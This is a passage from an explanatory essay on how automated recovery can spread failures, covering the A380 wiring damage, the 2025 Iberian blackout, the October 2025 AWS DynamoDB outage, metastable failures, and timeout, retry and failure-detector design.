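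Airliners are built to keep flying after losing an engine. The crew had procedures for that, for low hydraulic pressure and for the loss of an electrical circuit, but the burst engine caused all three at once. Flying debris hit two bundles of wires, one in the front edge of the left wing and the other under the fuselage, and damaged about 650 wires. According to a summary by the Flight Safety Foundation, most of the affected systems failed because their wiring was damaged, though the debris didn't hit the systems themselves.

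A function-by-function analysis would treat the hydraulics and the electrical supply separately, since neither needs the other's parts. On this aircraft, however, their wires followed the same route. To find such a link, an analyst has to examine the aircraft's layout rather than individual parts, looking for what lies close together and what a piece of flying metal would cut.

The A380's warning system, ECAM, displays each failure it detects and the procedure for dealing with it. Aircrew Buzz (2010), quoting the investigators' preliminary report, lists some of the messages the crew recalled: low pressure and low fluid in one hydraulic system, pump errors in the other, failures in two of the electrical supply systems, and two of the three remaining engines in a degraded mode. The third was in an alternate mode because the crew had followed one of the procedures. So the crew had to keep track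 of the effects of their own responses as well as the damage.

Each procedure dealt with a single system, and none covered this combination of damage, so the crew had to judge for themselves what the aircraft could still do. The many warnings made that harder, but a clearer display would not have given them a procedure for the combined damage.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal lost 5,900, which was all the power each country was using. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's presentation of its findings, calls the event the first overvoltage blackout in the European power system and attributes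 it to a combination of factors rather than a single root cause.

Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long high-voltage line supplies more than it absorbs when it carries little current. To keep the voltage down, operators then need generators or large, dedicated coils called shunt reactors to absorb the excess.

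In the half hour before the collapse, the grid oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France stopped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, these measures also raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Spain's reactors had to be switched by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use.

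Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage. For a power factor f, the ratio is tan(arccos f), or about 0.203 if f = 0.98. When large plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts from 12:32 onwards, the grid therefore lost roughly 100 megavars of absorption, as Albustami and Taha calculate, just as the voltage was already rising. Relays then began to disconnect plants:

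| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
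| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 megavars. Without them, the voltage rose further and brought other plants closer to their limits. Relays disconnect a plant at high voltage to protect its equipment, but here each disconnection raised the voltage at neighbouring plants.

The voltage on the main grid near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts just before the first disconnection, below the 420-kilovolt upper limit in most of Europe. Relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on the far side of its transformer. The voltage there can be closer to the limit than on the main grid, so operators watching the main grid could not see how little margin was left.

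Both countries had automatic defence plans, designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall. The plans respond with load shedding, which disconnects pumps and then blocks of customers until consumption matches the remaining supply. On 28 April, the grid suddenly lost generation, its frequency fell and load shedding began. Power Magazine reports that the panel found the plans had worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had reached much the same conclusion nine months earlier. It had an interest in showing that its equipment worked, but the independent panel's agreement makes the claim more credible.

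Load shedding may even have made the overvoltage worse. Disconnecting customers reduces the current in the lines, which then supply more reactive power than they absorb. A June 2025 press release, reproduced in WattClarity's *News Release on the blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, raised this possibility, and Albustami and Taha include the disconnection of load and pumps among the causes of the final voltage rise. Load shedding did not start the cascade, since the plants near Granada and Badajoz had already gone offline.

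Manual control was also too slow for the last 38 seconds, and only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage rise, according to the panel's report as Albustami and Taha cite it. Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents was not made for events this fast either. Under the scale, a voltage violation counts only after 30 seconds, but voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16, according to a passage of the report that gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces.

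The panel found that some plants had relay settings that broke the rules and disconnected too early, and that some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. But the rules themselves left hardly any margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The wind and solar plants that did not respond to the voltage were following Spanish regulations.

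Albustami and Taha argue that the exact path of the blackout was hard to predict but the mechanism was not, because the thin margins, fixed power factors and hand-operated reactors were all visible beforehand. In a simulated grid with the same weaknesses, their screening program flagged the drop in output that set off the cascade as dangerous before it occurred. But it also flagged 45 of the other 73 events it examined, so an operator would have learned that the grid was fragile, but not which event to prepare for. The test was also done after the blackout, when the mechanism was known, and used only simulations.

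### Can systems adapt instead?

Like the AI agents that write their own repairs, some robots work out a response to damage instead of looking one up. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a six-legged robot. Before deployment, a computer simulated the robot's undamaged body and collected about 13,000 different ways of walking, each with an expected speed. After an injury, the robot tried the most promising gait and measured how fast it actually moved. If the result was poor, it lowered the expected speeds of similar gaits and tried a different one. Without diagnosing the damage, it found a gait that worked in less than two minutes for five kinds of injury, including missing legs. A robotic arm also adapted to 14 combinations of broken joints.

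This is strong evidence that a machine can recover from damage nobody listed. But the method needs a working battery, computer and speed measurement, and it cannot help if the damage rules out every gait in the collection. It also relies on a model of the intact body. Hu, Lin and Lipson addressed that last weakness in *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (2025), where a robot learned a model of its own body from video and used it to notice damage and adjust its movements. This approach also needs a working camera.

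Software allows more experimentation, because a program can often return to an earlier state. Monperrus notes that Hadoop, a system for storing large amounts of data, contains 9,888 pieces of error-handling code, all written in advance by people who could not foresee every failure. He describes an earlier system, Assure, that reuses such code for errors it was not written for. For example, code that handles a missing file may also handle an unreadable one. He proposes that programs also search for new recoveries and test them by deliberately causing small failures during normal operation. This is a research agenda without experimental results. Monperrus concedes that failures may be too varied for such a search and that nobody knows whether the deliberate failures would stay under control.

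Trial and error also takes time, and the system must be able to survive failed trials. A robot that falls over in a laboratory can get up and try another gait. The Iberian grid had 38 seconds, and a wrong attempt could have disconnected more plants. When there is enough time, people can adapt the system. In 2019, one of the units that measure the DSCOVR spacecraft's rotation showed signs of failing. Engineers rewrote the flight software so that the spacecraft could operate without gyroscopes, and Leitner reports that it returned to full operation.

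## How automated repair can spread a failure

On the Iberian grid, relays that protected individual plants pushed up the voltage at neighbouring ones. Large cloud services have a similar weakness, because programs add, remove and replace servers all day without a person's approval. The best-documented recent example is the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. It lasted about 14 and a half hours and disrupted thousands of websites and apps, including Signal, Slack and Zoom, according to Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence of events, with all times in Pacific Daylight Time.

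### How an old plan emptied an address record

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells and also uses for many of its own services. To reach it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, and gets back the numerical addresses of load balancers. A service this large has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and they have to change whenever a load balancer breaks or a new one is added.

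Two kinds of program maintain these records. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each address and the share of traffic each should get. A DNS Enactor copies the plan into DNS. Three Enactors work independently in three of AWS's separate zones, so that losing one does not stop the updates. On the night of 19 October, one of them was slow and another was fast:

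1. The slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It was, so the Enactor began copying it into DNS, address by address. Unusually long delays forced it to retry several addresses.
2. The Planner went on writing newer plans. The fast Enactor picked up one of the newest and quickly applied it to every address.
3. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up job, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
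4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its own old one. It did not repeat its check, which was out of date by now.
5. The clean-up job deleted the old plan because of its age, although that plan was now in force. This removed every numerical address from DynamoDB's record.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which the programs act. With only one Enactor, there would have been no newer plan from another Enactor to overwrite, but a crash would have stopped all updates.

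The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. The Planner's next plan should have filled it again, but deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state in which none of the three redundant Enactors could apply any plan. Engineers had to correct the record by hand. They identified DNS as the source of the problem by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15, temporary measures had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools the engineers needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25.

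Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes, as their computers discarded old stored DNS answers. A computer can also store the answer that a name has no address, so it keeps failing after the record is back. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said in a talk that such stored answers made the incident worse, according to Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025).

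Gergely asked why one Enactor was so slow and why the clean-up job could empty a live record. Howard answered part of the first question in his talk. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of the talk, describes unusual delays in acquiring the locks that keep Enactors from changing the same record at once. It also describes a race between three Enactors, while the AWS summary mentions only two.

### Why the servers did not recover with the database

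EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. For each physical machine that runs them, a management program holds a lease, a time-limited record that the program is in charge of that machine. To keep the lease, it must complete a check of the machine every few minutes, and this check depends on DynamoDB. The checks began failing at 11:48 p.m., and the leases gradually ran out over the next two and a half hours. Existing virtual servers kept running, but a machine without a lease could not accept new ones.

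When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the management program started setting up new leases across the region. It had to reach so many machines that attempts timed out before they finished, and the program queued more. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse".

An invented example shows how such a collapse can happen. Suppose a manager looks after 100,000 machines, and each machine's lease expires after 600 seconds unless the manager renews it. That requires about 167 renewals a second, and the manager can normally handle 200. After an outage, all 100,000 leases have expired, and the long queue slows the manager to 50 renewals a second. Requests time out after 600 seconds in the queue. By then, the manager has completed 50 × 600 = 30,000 requests, and the other 70,000 time out and rejoin the queue. Meanwhile, the first of the 30,000 new leases are about to expire.

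At 50 renewals a second, the manager would get through the queue in 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, if leases never expired. But they expire after 600 seconds, so at that rate it can never keep more than 30,000 active. The database works again and the manager is constantly busy, but 70,000 machines remain unusable. If engineers clear the queue and the manager returns to 200 renewals a second, it can set up all 100,000 leases in 500 seconds, which is within the limit.

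AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several measures without success. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected hosts of the management program, which emptied the queues and shortened processing times. By 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database had recovered, every machine in the region had a lease.

### Health checks that removed healthy servers

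The delay had created another backlog. Network Manager, the program that sends each new virtual server its network settings, had hours of changes to catch up on. From 6:21 a.m. it fell noticeably behind, so new servers started but could not communicate properly. These delays lasted until 10:36 a.m.

AWS also sells a load balancing service with a health checker that works much like the one in the online shop. During the backlog, the checker brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The checker repeatedly took them out of DNS and put them back when the next check succeeded. This extra work overloaded the checker and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in whole zones out of service. Applications whose remaining servers could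 not carry the load had more connection errors.

Engineers learned of the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. they turned off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy load balancers back into service and ended the additional connection errors. They turned failover back on at 2:09 p.m., shortly after EC2 recovered.

The false alarms also spread to Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks led automation to terminate servers that Lambda needed, although EC2 could not yet supply enough new ones. Redshift, a database for analysing large amounts of data, automatically replaces a machine when its login credentials expire. During the outage, it started such replacements before new machines were available, and a database in the middle of a replacement could not answer queries. Operators restored the last of these databases at 4:05 a.m. on 21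 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage had ended.

Even a successful failover did not always help. The website where customers open support cases switched to another region as planned, but a program that supplies account data then returned invalid data. AWS had designed the site to bypass that program if it did not respond, but had not planned for invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 a.m.

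After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition and add protection against applying wrong plans. It also announced three other changes:

- A limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.
- A test suite that exercises the recovery of EC2 leases.
- A limit on incoming work in EC2's network-settings systems that depends on the length of the queue.

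Fixing the race condition prevents one trigger, but these three changes could also help after an outage with a different cause. It is too early to tell whether they work. AWS had published no summary of a later major outage by July 2026, but nearly 15 months had also passed without one before October 2025.

### Metastable failures

The lease collapse fits a pattern that *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) calls a metastable failure, an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger has disappeared. It requires a trigger, such as the loss of DynamoDB, and a sustaining loop, such as leases that expire and return to the queue. Bronson and colleagues noticed that the loop often comes from a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, because people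 in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known of such problems.

In many metastable failures, no part is still broken once the trigger is gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which is a fast store of recent answers, handles 90 per cent of requests, so the service can take 3,000 a second. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 requests go to the database, which is so overloaded that they time out. The cache fills only with answers from the database, so it stays empty. Both parts work, but the service stays down until someone cuts traffic to what the database can handle alone, about a tenth of normal.

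Huang and colleagues calculate how much load a system can carry and still be certain to recover unaided:

C_stable = C_norm / (w_L × w_C)

Here C_norm is the system's normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the lease example, the normal capacity is 200 renewals a second and the queue can divide it by four, so C_stable is 50. The normal load of 167 is below the normal capacity but above C_stable, so the manager might not recover by itself. It would be certain to recover only if it had fewer than 30,000 machines.

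Above C_stable, a system may still recover, depending on how large the trigger is and how long it lasts. A short trigger can end before the loop has built up. Operators usually accept this risk because the spare capacity needed to avoid it is expensive. The lease manager would need more than three times its capacity to be safe with 100,000 machines. Some systems do have that much spare capacity. One database cluster in the survey by Huang and colleagues normally used only 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity, and it recovered without help after a severe overload.

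For the survey, Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 metastable failures, and added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases come from 11 organisations, and a few are only plausibly metastable because the reports lack detail. Retries were the most common sustaining loop, involved in more than half the cases. About 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or undetected bugs. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and the longest lasted more than three days. In over 55 per cent of cases, engineers reduced the load directly, for example by rejecting requests.

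The survey cannot show how often metastable failures happen, because companies seldom publish reports on small incidents. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes them as rare among all failures but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. Huang and colleagues counted at least four among 15 major AWS outages. AWS has since published three more summaries, including one on the lease collapse of October 2025, which brings the count to at least five out of 18.

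### Repairs that undo each other

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains metastable failures in terms of the parts of a system. Each part has a measure of how far it is from where it should be, such as the number of missing servers. A part's own actions never increase its measure, but they can increase another part's. If these effects form a circle, the parts can keep each other from recovering. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such a circle a metastable fault and prove that, under the assumptions of their model, no metastable failure can happen without one. The fault alone does not cause a failure, because the order of the actions determines whether the helpful or the harmful ones prevail.

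In one reported incident at a large gaming company, a cluster manager, a program much like the shop's health checker, had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Active servers regularly sent it a heartbeat, a short message showing they were running. When a server's heartbeat failed to arrive, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one.

After several servers crashed, the rest took over their work and became so busy that they stopped sending heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Sleep took effect immediately, but waking a server took longer because the system first had to set up a virtual machine. Meanwhile, even fewer servers shared the load. When the new ones woke, they were overloaded too and missed their heartbeats. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

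Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that waits before putting a silent server to sleep. The wait must be longer than the time needed to wake a server plus the time the manager allows for a heartbeat. If those times are 60 seconds and 10 seconds, a silent server stays in service for more than 70 seconds, by which time its replacement is working. The designers do not need to know why the server went silent. They proved that the manager always recovers in a model of the system, assuming that crashed servers eventually return and that the minimum number of servers can carry the load. The paper reports no use of the new manager on the gaming platform.

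A search for such feedback loops can miss one that runs through something outside the software. In another case that Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite, an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat. A temperature-control program put the server to sleep, and the load balancer classified it as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. Designers of load balancers rarely include temperature in their models.

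The alternating health checks at AWS resemble the gaming company's sleeping and waking servers. It is unclear from the published account whether the checks would also have kept alternating after the network delays that triggered the failover ended, because engineers disabled the failover an hour before that.

Testing before release finds few of these loops because they may appear only under heavy load and after a particular disturbance. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose combining mathematical models of queues with simulators and imitation services to predict when a service is vulnerable, and they demonstrate the method on a simple example.

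### Mistakes in error-handling code

Ordinary programming mistakes in error-handling code can also cause recovery to spread a failure. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied how well such code worked in five widely used open-source systems for storing and processing data. They randomly sampled 198 failures from serious problems users had reported since 2010. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access to the system or their data.

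In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been serious, and faulty handling turned it into a disaster. Among the other failures, the share was only 25 per cent. Yuan and colleagues sorted the mistakes by how hard they would have been to find:

| Mistake in the error-handling code | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only recorded it | 25 per cent |
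| It shut down the whole cluster over an error that did not call for this | 8 per cent |
| The programmer had left a note such as "TODO" instead of finishing it | 2 per cent |
| It was wrong in a way that running it once in a test would have revealed | 23 per cent |
| It had a more complex bug | 34 per cent |

One of the unfinished handlers disabled a cluster of 4,000 machines. In one of the complex bugs, a single computer with defective memory misread stored data and reported almost every block as corrupt. The storage system, which was supposed to stop using damaged copies, accepted the reports without checking the copies itself and marked every copy of the affected blocks as corrupt. This made the data unavailable to everyone, whereas the faulty computer alone could have caused trouble only for its own user.

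These percentages don't measure how often error handling fails, because nobody files a bug report when it works, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves those cases out. A high share is also expected in systems built to survive the loss of any one part, because a total outage there usually means that recovery went wrong somewhere. Still, a small program that Yuan and colleagues wrote to look for simple mistakes in error handling would have prevented about a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems it could check. It also found 121 new bugs in nine systems, including some systems that their developers already tested by injecting errors.

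The study is now twelve years old, and 21 of its 48 catastrophic failures come from a single system, HBase, so it is weak evidence of how good error handling is today. Newer research has tended to examine particular mechanisms, such as retries. In *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, Mehan and Saluja (2026) found that retries reduced the share of successful requests from 55.4 to 41.5 per cent when failures were correlated.

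An AWS outage in April 2011 illustrates both kinds of problem. Engineers made a configuration change that sent traffic over a backup network too small to carry it. Storage servers began to fail, and others searched for new places to keep their data. Yuan and colleagues blame the search code, which retried at short intervals when it found no space, adding to the congestion. Huang and colleagues classify the outage as metastable and say it lasted almost 67 hours.

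### The comparison with manual operation

AWS calls automation "crucial" for keeping its DNS records up to date. The company is defending its own design, but the number of records supports its claim. An engineer checking one record a minute, nonstop, would need more than four months to get through 200,000, and by then most of the checks would be out of date. On 20 October, people needed more than two and a half hours to repair the records for one service, even with several teams and the whole company's attention on it. If every broken load balancer had to wait for a person, customers would notice far more small failures.

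AWS ran DynamoDB without the Planner and Enactors for a while after the outage, so it can evidently manage without them for a limited time. It has not explained how it updated the records during that period or how much extra work this took.

Human error also causes failures. A mistake started the 2011 outage, and the survey by Huang and colleagues lists faulty configuration changes and software releases among the common triggers. Engineers often make such changes with automated tools, so these cases do not show that manual operation is worse. But removing the automation would leave a major source of failures in place.

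Incident reports make automation look worse than it is because they describe only the repairs that went wrong. Long-term availability is a better measure. Roman Siewko, a consultant quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, put AWS's availability at 99.84 per cent over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95 per cent over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in the year, roughly the length of this outage, and about 22 hours in the five years. InfoQ does not explain how he counted partial outages, and a company-wide figure is a poor guide to any one customer's experience. There is also no comparable manually run service to measure AWS against.

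## Timeouts, retries and watchdog timers

Several of these outages got worse because one program wrongly treated another as failed. The gaming company's cluster manager did this with busy servers, and AWS's health checker did it with working load balancers. Better programming can make such mistakes rarer, but on most networks it cannot rule them out.

### Slow or dead

Suppose the shop's health checker sends a test request to server A and gets no answer for 30 seconds. A may have crashed, or it may be busy and about to answer. If working servers always answered within 20 seconds, this silence would mean that A had crashed. But on an ordinary network, queues, lost messages and overloaded machines can delay an answer by any amount, so a longer silence makes a crash more likely but never certain.

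Computer scientists call a system without such limits asynchronous. A 1985 proof shows that if even one computer in such a system may crash, no procedure without random choices can guarantee that the others will agree on anything, such as which of them is in charge. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, traced this result to the difficulty of telling a crashed program from a "very slow" one. They proposed giving each program a failure detector, a component that lists the programs that currently appear to have crashed. The detector can be wrong, and it can later remove a program from the list.

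Failure detectors can be described by their completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that the detector eventually and permanently suspects every crashed program. Accuracy limits how often it suspects programs that are still running. Neither property is useful alone, because a detector could be complete by suspecting every program or perfectly accurate by suspecting none.

Programs can reach agreement if a majority of them keep working and at least one working program goes unsuspected for long enough, even if the detectors keep wrongly suspecting all the others. If the detectors are less accurate than that, the programs may never reach a decision, but they will not reach two different ones.

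A false suspicion does little harm here because the suspected program keeps running and can still take part. An earlier system, Isis, forced suspected programs to crash, so even a false suspicion became true. The shop's health checker works more like Isis, since it replaces server A whether or not A was dead.

Most failure detectors rely on a timeout, the longest time a program waits for a message before it treats the sender as failed. Chandra and Toueg describe a method that lengthens the timeout after each false alarm. In many practical systems this eventually stops the false alarms, but a real crash then takes longer to detect.

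### Choosing a timeout

No timeout is right in every case, but engineers can choose roughly how often it will be wrong. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that Amazon's engineers first decide what share of false timeouts, in which the program gives up on a healthy request, they can accept, for example 0.1 per cent. They then set the timeout at the 99.9th percentile of the service's normal response time, within which 999 out of 1,000 requests finish. If a web page depends on 100 such requests, about one page load in ten will have at least one false timeout.

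These figures hold only under normal conditions. Suppose response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 100 milliseconds, and the timeout is set at the 99.9th percentile, about 690 milliseconds. If heavier load doubles the average, 3.2 per cent of requests time out even though no server has failed. If it triples the average, 10 per cent do, a hundred times the intended rate.

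A service with very consistent response times is even more sensitive to added delay. If nearly all requests take between 10 and 12 milliseconds and the timeout is 12, an extra three milliseconds makes them all time out. Amazon's engineers add a margin to the timeout for such services. They also allow for network delays when the two programs are far apart.

Measurements can also miss rare but harmless events. On one Amazon system, a timeout of about 20 milliseconds worked well except just after engineers installed a new release. New servers had to set up secure connections, which took longer than 20 milliseconds. The engineers first lengthened the timeout for this case, and later had each server set up its connections before receiving requests.

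A timeout that is too long ties up memory and connections while the program waits. If the program sends 100 requests a second to an unresponsive service, a one-second timeout leaves 100 requests waiting at any moment, while a 30-second timeout leaves 3,000. The program may then run out of memory or connections and fail too.

### Suspicion on a scale

A timeout gives only a yes-or-no answer. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, describe a detector that instead produces a number, φ, which rises the longer a heartbeat is overdue. The detector stores the arrival times of recent heartbeats, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the intervals between them, and assumes that the intervals follow a normal distribution. Then

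φ = −log₁₀ P_later(t_now − T_last)

Here t_now is the current time, T_last is when the last heartbeat arrived, and P_later(t) is the probability that a heartbeat arrives more than t after the previous one. Only one in ten heartbeats from a working program would be this late at φ = 1, and only one in a thousand at φ = 3.

The program that uses the detector chooses a threshold for φ. If heartbeats arrive once a second on average, the thresholds correspond to these waiting times:

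| Threshold | Chance that a working program is this late | Wait if the standard deviation is 0.1 seconds | Wait if it is 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1.13 seconds | 1.64 seconds |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.31 seconds | 2.55 seconds |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 1.56 seconds | 3.81 seconds |

On an irregular network, the same threshold gives a longer wait. Different thresholds can also trigger different responses. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master program that distributes jobs to workers. At a low φ, the master only stops sending new jobs to a silent worker. At a moderate φ, it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high φ, it removes the worker and frees its resources. A false alarm at the lowest level does almost no harm, so the master can act on weak evidence there and remove a worker only when the evidence is strong.

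In a week-long test in April 2004, a computer in Switzerland sent about ten heartbeats a second to one in Japan. Neither computer failed, so every suspicion was a false alarm. The network lost about 0.4 per cent of the 5.8 million heartbeats, often several in a row, and the longest gap lasted about two minutes. Single lost heartbeats caused false alarms until the φ threshold was somewhere between 8 and 12. According to the formula, a threshold of 8 should produce one false alarm in 100 million heartbeats, far more than the test sent. The normal distribution describes small variations in delay fairly well, but under it a lost message is almost impossible. Values of φ are therefore useful for ranking degrees of suspicion, but not as literal probabilities.

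The new detector was also about as fast and accurate as an earlier adaptive one, so its advantage is that it offers a choice of thresholds. Some widely used software includes it. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* describes a version that uses one heartbeat a second by default. The data-storage system Hazelcast offers the φ detector as an option, but its default is a fixed deadline, according to Hazelcast's *Failure Detector Configuration*.

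### Correcting or tolerating a suspected fault

A repair program that detects a possible fault can correct it immediately or wait in case the unresponsive part starts responding again. Nikolić, Jubatyrov and Pournaras (2020), in *Self-healing Dilemmas in Distributed Systems*, tested how much this choice matters. In their prototype network, each of 3,000 nodes represented one household and kept its own running total of all the households' power use, based on real data from Irish electricity meters. When a node failed, the others had to subtract its share from their totals. If they subtracted the share of a node that was only slow, the repair itself made the totals wrong.

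Nikolić and colleagues tested a repair program that waited between 25 and 200 seconds before it treated a silent node as failed. Between 10 and 80 per cent of the nodes failed, in one, two or four batches. The researchers tried 29 waiting times with each combination of failures, 696 settings in all.

With a wait of 25 seconds, the totals were less accurate than with no repair, whatever the number and timing of the failures. With the best wait for each case, repair reduced the error. Without repair, the error was 28 per cent higher on average, but only 4 per cent higher when a fifth of the nodes had failed. False alarms did the least damage at waits of roughly 90 to 110 seconds. These times apply only to this network, since they depend on its size and on how its nodes exchange messages. The broader result, that a badly timed repair can be worse than none, fits the cloud outages.

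Nikolić and colleagues also give a condition under which waiting is the better choice. Let t be the waiting time before a repair starts and c the time the repair takes. Let r be the time the node needs to come back by itself and p the time the news of its return takes to spread. Waiting is better if

t + c > r + p

For example, if the repair starts after 90 seconds and takes 30, it finishes two minutes after the fault. If the node only needs a 60-second restart and news of its recovery takes 20 seconds to spread, the problem is over after 80 seconds and the repair is pointless. But the restart time, r, is unknown when the repair program has to decide whether to act. The program can only estimate r from earlier faults, and for a node that has died permanently, r is infinite.

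### Retries and how to limit them

After a timeout, the simplest response is to send the request again. If each attempt fails independently one time in a hundred, three attempts all fail only one time in a million. But the Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because each one takes up more of the server's time to improve the chances of a single request. Retries do little harm when failures are rare, but they worsen the overload when that is what caused the failures.

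The effect multiplies in a service with several layers. Suppose a customer's request passes through five layers of programs before it reaches a database, and each layer makes up to three attempts. If the database stops answering, the lowest layer sends three queries for each request it receives. The layer above also makes three attempts, so the database gets nine queries. With all five layers retrying, one customer click can produce 3⁵ = 243 queries, compared with three if only one layer retries.

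A timeout also leaves it unclear whether the server carried out the request. The shop's payment program may charge a customer's card and then lose the connection before confirming the payment. A retry would charge the card again. To prevent this, the shop can attach a unique number to each payment, so the payment program recognises a repeated request and does not charge twice. Engineers call such an operation idempotent, and Amazon considers operations with side effects unsafe to retry unless they are idempotent.

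Exponential backoff lengthens the wait before each retry, for example from one second to two, four and then eight. Programs usually cap the wait, which would otherwise soon become far too long. But clients that have reached the cap keep retrying at a steady rate, so Amazon's engineers nearly always limit the number of attempts as well. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises customers to do the same and warns that unlimited retries create backlogs that lead to metastable failures, which are overloads that persist after their trigger is gone.

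Backoff alone does not spread out retries from clients that failed at the same moment. If 1,000 clients lose their connection together and each waits exactly two seconds, the server gets 1,000 requests at once. If each waits a random time between zero and two seconds, the server gets about 50 requests every tenth of a second. Engineers call this randomness jitter. According to a 2023 update to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015), most AWS software development kits now support both backoff and jitter.

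Amazon's engineers also spread out the start times of regular jobs, such as nightly backups, but they give each machine the same delay every time. If two jobs interfere with each other, they do so every night, and people can spot the pattern.

A retry budget limits the number of retries rather than their timing. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*, a chapter on practice at Google, describes two limits. A request gets at most three attempts, and a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10 per cent of its requests. If a data centre is rejecting most requests, the first limit alone lets traffic grow to almost three times its normal level. Adding the second limit reduces this to about 1.1 times. Each request also carries a count of earlier attempts, which a server can use to estimate whether other servers are overloaded too. If many requests are on their second or third attempt, the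 server returns an error that forbids further retries.

A budget also blocks some useful retries. If 30 per cent of requests fail at random, a client with a 10 per cent limit can retry only about a third of them, even if nearly all would succeed the second time. Amazon's version is more lenient in short disturbances. A client might start with 100 tokens, use one for each retry and regain one every second. It can retry freely until the tokens run out, so in a long outage it eventually slows to one retry a second.

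Amazon's engineers prefer this to a circuit breaker, which stops all requests to a service once errors pass a threshold. Like a fallback, a circuit breaker adds a separate operating mode that is hard to test, and it can delay recovery.

### The DynamoDB outage of September 2015

Ten years before the empty address record, the same AWS database service failed because of a timeout. DynamoDB splits large tables into partitions and spreads them over many storage servers. A separate metadata service keeps a list of each server's partitions, and the servers regularly request their current lists from it. A server that does not receive its list in time stops accepting customers' requests and requests the list again. AWS does not explain this rule, but a server with an outdated list could presumably return wrong results.

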